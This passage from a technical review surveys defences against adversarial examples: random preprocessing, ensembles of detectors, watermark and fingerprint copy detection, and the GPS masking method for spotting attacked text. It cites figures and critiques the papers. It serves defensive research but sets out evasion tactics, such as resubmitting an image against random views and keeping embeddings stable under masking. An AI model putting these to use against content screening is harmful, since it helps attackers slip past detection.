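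Fresh randomness also has a drawback that a fixed set of views doesn't. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image again and again. If a random view catches it 90% of the time, ten submissions give him a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A detector that uses the same views every time gives the same answer every time. (A platform that acts on the first few matches, as suggested earlier, reduces this problem.)

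Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random noise in three published defences to test whether their protection came from the randomness. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions performed the same under attack once the vote included about five noisy copies, so the protection came from combining several results. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns restored it to 88%. Alternating between three patterns adds little randomness, so it is unlikely to have made the network itself more stable. The attack may instead have been less effective because the gradient changed between steps.

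### Random preprocessing and invariance

Most defences that add random steps to classifiers have failed. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three of them, including one based on random cropping and rescaling, although the attacks took more effort when there was more randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't rely on it in a principled way.

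Many of these defences can be broken without a special attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on five randomised defences without the averaging. With more steps or smaller ones, the plain attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the pictures. One of the five was a random rescaling defence like the one tested on face encoders in RobFR, and 200 ordinary gradient steps broke it every time. Averaging helped against stronger randomness. When the defence added heavy Gaussian noise, attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it, for the same number of gradient computations.

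Gao and colleagues then describe how retraining a classifier can weaken the defence that random transformations provide, a problem that matters even more for copy detection. A random transformation makes an ordinary classifier less accurate, so engineers retrain the classifier to give the same answer whatever the transformation. The better the retraining works, the less the transformation protects the classifier. If it works perfectly, the network gives the same answer with or without the transformation, and the attacker can ignore it. In their experiments with up to six random transformations, retraining restored accuracy to above 90% and raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

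A copy detector is already close to that limit, because engineers train its encoder to match pictures that people have cropped, resized or compressed. Random cropping is therefore a weak defence for the encoders that do this best. Gao and colleagues mention one exception: the encoder could be stable on ordinary pictures and unstable only on attacked ones. They also suggest dividing a task into independent subproblems, each of which the model solves well, so that an attack on one doesn't carry over to the others. In the formula, that means finding views with a low c.

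Random steps help against an attacker who can make only a few queries, as random cropping did for AdvQDet. Keeping the choice of steps secret helps for the same reason, but only if there are many plausible choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that engineers draw on a limited set of common preprocessing steps, which attackers can approximate. The paper proposes encrypting the input with a secret key, in blocks of 16 bytes, before the model processes it. A similarity detector couldn't easily use this method, because changing one pixel value would scramble its whole block, and the encoder would no longer produce similar embeddings for two nearly identical photographs.

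For scanning on users' own phones, Jain and colleagues also considered transforming the image before hashing it, but they concluded that no straightforward countermeasure works against their attack. They expect longer hashes to reduce false matches, which would allow the scanner to compare more views.

### Several weak detectors

Different detectors should have less similar gradients than crops of one picture, but they may have more in common than their designs suggest. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this by combining three detectors of attacked images, each built by a different team, and flagging a picture if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier with no detector took an average ℓ2 change of 0.11, or half a grey level. Fooling it while evading all three detectors took 0.18, or 0.8 grey levels, which the paper says was only slightly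 more than evading the strongest detector alone required.

To find out why, the team attacked each detector separately and tried the results on the other two:

| Attack computed against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added very little, since almost anything that fooled either of the others fooled it as well.

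Another defence in the study combined a general classifier of handwritten digits with 20 specialists that each covered only some of the digits. To get a wrong digit accepted unanimously, an attacker had to fool 11 networks at once. If the networks' gradients had been unrelated and their margins equal, this would have taken 3.3 times the change needed to fool one network. It took only 1.81 times that change, which corresponds to a correlation between gradients of c = 0.24. The true correlation may be higher, because the attack on the 11 networks had to produce a chosen digit, which is harder than causing any mistake.

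He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs for the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a blurred version, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. On CIFAR-10, evading the combined check took an average change of 0.601, while defeating the colour reduction alone took 0.945. A picture that evades the combined check will usually defeat the colour reduction too, because its outputs must be similar for all three versions. The search that produced the 0.945 figure therefore probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, and the combination may have added protection that the comparison doesn't show.

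### Recent tests on copy detection

These older experiments used classifiers and tiny images. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) provides a much closer test. It compares two ways of finding the origin record of an image that has lost it. A watermark is an invisible signal that the publisher adds to the image, and a fingerprint is an embedding or hash that a service looks up in a registry. Both methods were tested on the same attacked copies and did not always fail on the same ones. At least one method worked for 69% of the image copies, and the other 31% evaded both.

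The study also shows how one view can make an any-match rule unreliable. For every version of TrustMark, one of the watermarks, the detector fired on 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures without a watermark. A service that accepted any such signal would get all of these false alarms, however strict its fingerprint threshold was, so Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the specific message the service expects. The views can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed ISCC, a standardised image hash, so much that 62.0% of the pictures no longer matched their originals. Presumably a service can avoid this by storing the hash of the watermarked version.

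Instead of using the any-match rule, a system can require a second check to agree with the first. The second check removes false matches, so the first can use a looser threshold and catch more altered copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this with geometric verification, which tests whether matching details in two pictures also line up in position. At the same false-match rate, it didn't improve detection in any of the image systems they tested. The best copy detectors, using one embedding per picture, found up to 75.5% of transformed pictures with one false match per ten million comparisons.

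None of these results gives the correlation c for several views of a similarity detector. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) tests a range of image encoders, one at a time, with a 20-step white-box attack that lowers the similarity of genuine pairs of copies. Running the same attack against several encoders at once, and comparing the budget it needs with the budget for a single encoder, would directly measure the gain from using several.

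### Masking words to detect an altered text

Views can also reveal that someone has tampered with an input, even when no view matches a reference. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, do this for text classifiers. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the text's embedding by averaging the vectors of its tokens.
2. Rank the words by importance, for instance by how strongly the classifier's loss responds to each word's vector.
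3. Mask the 20 most important words one at a time, and measure the cosine distance between each masked copy's embedding and the original.
4. Pass these distances and the importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network that decides whether the text has been altered.

The idea is that an attack leaves a text close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its embedding is unstable. On average, masking a word moved the embedding by a cosine distance of 0.014 in ordinary texts and 0.028 in attacked ones, or about 10° and 14°. The ratio between the two distances was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words. This suggests that an attack makes the whole text's embedding less stable, which doesn't fit well with their claim that the altered words are especially sensitive.

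The tests used film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and news articles (AG News), with two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and three attacks. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, while DeepWordBug misspells them. Each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack had 1,000 test texts, half of them attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the method and two earlier detectors, averaged over the datasets and classifiers.

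| Attack | GPS, important words | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% | 85% |

The paper's summary figure of over 85% is accurate as an average, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are lower, down to 75.5% for film reviews with DeBERTa. Masking five words worked almost as well as masking 50. The detector usually kept working on a dataset, classifier or attack that it hadn't seen in training. The one clear exception was after training on misspellings, when its F1 score fell from 0.943 on that attack to 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

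These error rates are too high for screening ordinary traffic. The extended version, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), gives more detailed results for one variant on news articles. That variant found 92.0% of the attacked texts, but its precision of 77.2% means it also flagged about 27% of the harmless ones.

Tuck and Verma didn't test an adaptive attacker. All three attacks aim only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose word changes that keep the embedding stable under masking, or change the text slightly more than necessary so that it ends up further from the boundary. The method would have the same problem in copy detection, because a text that crosses the similarity threshold by a comfortable distance may no longer show the instability that the detector relies on.
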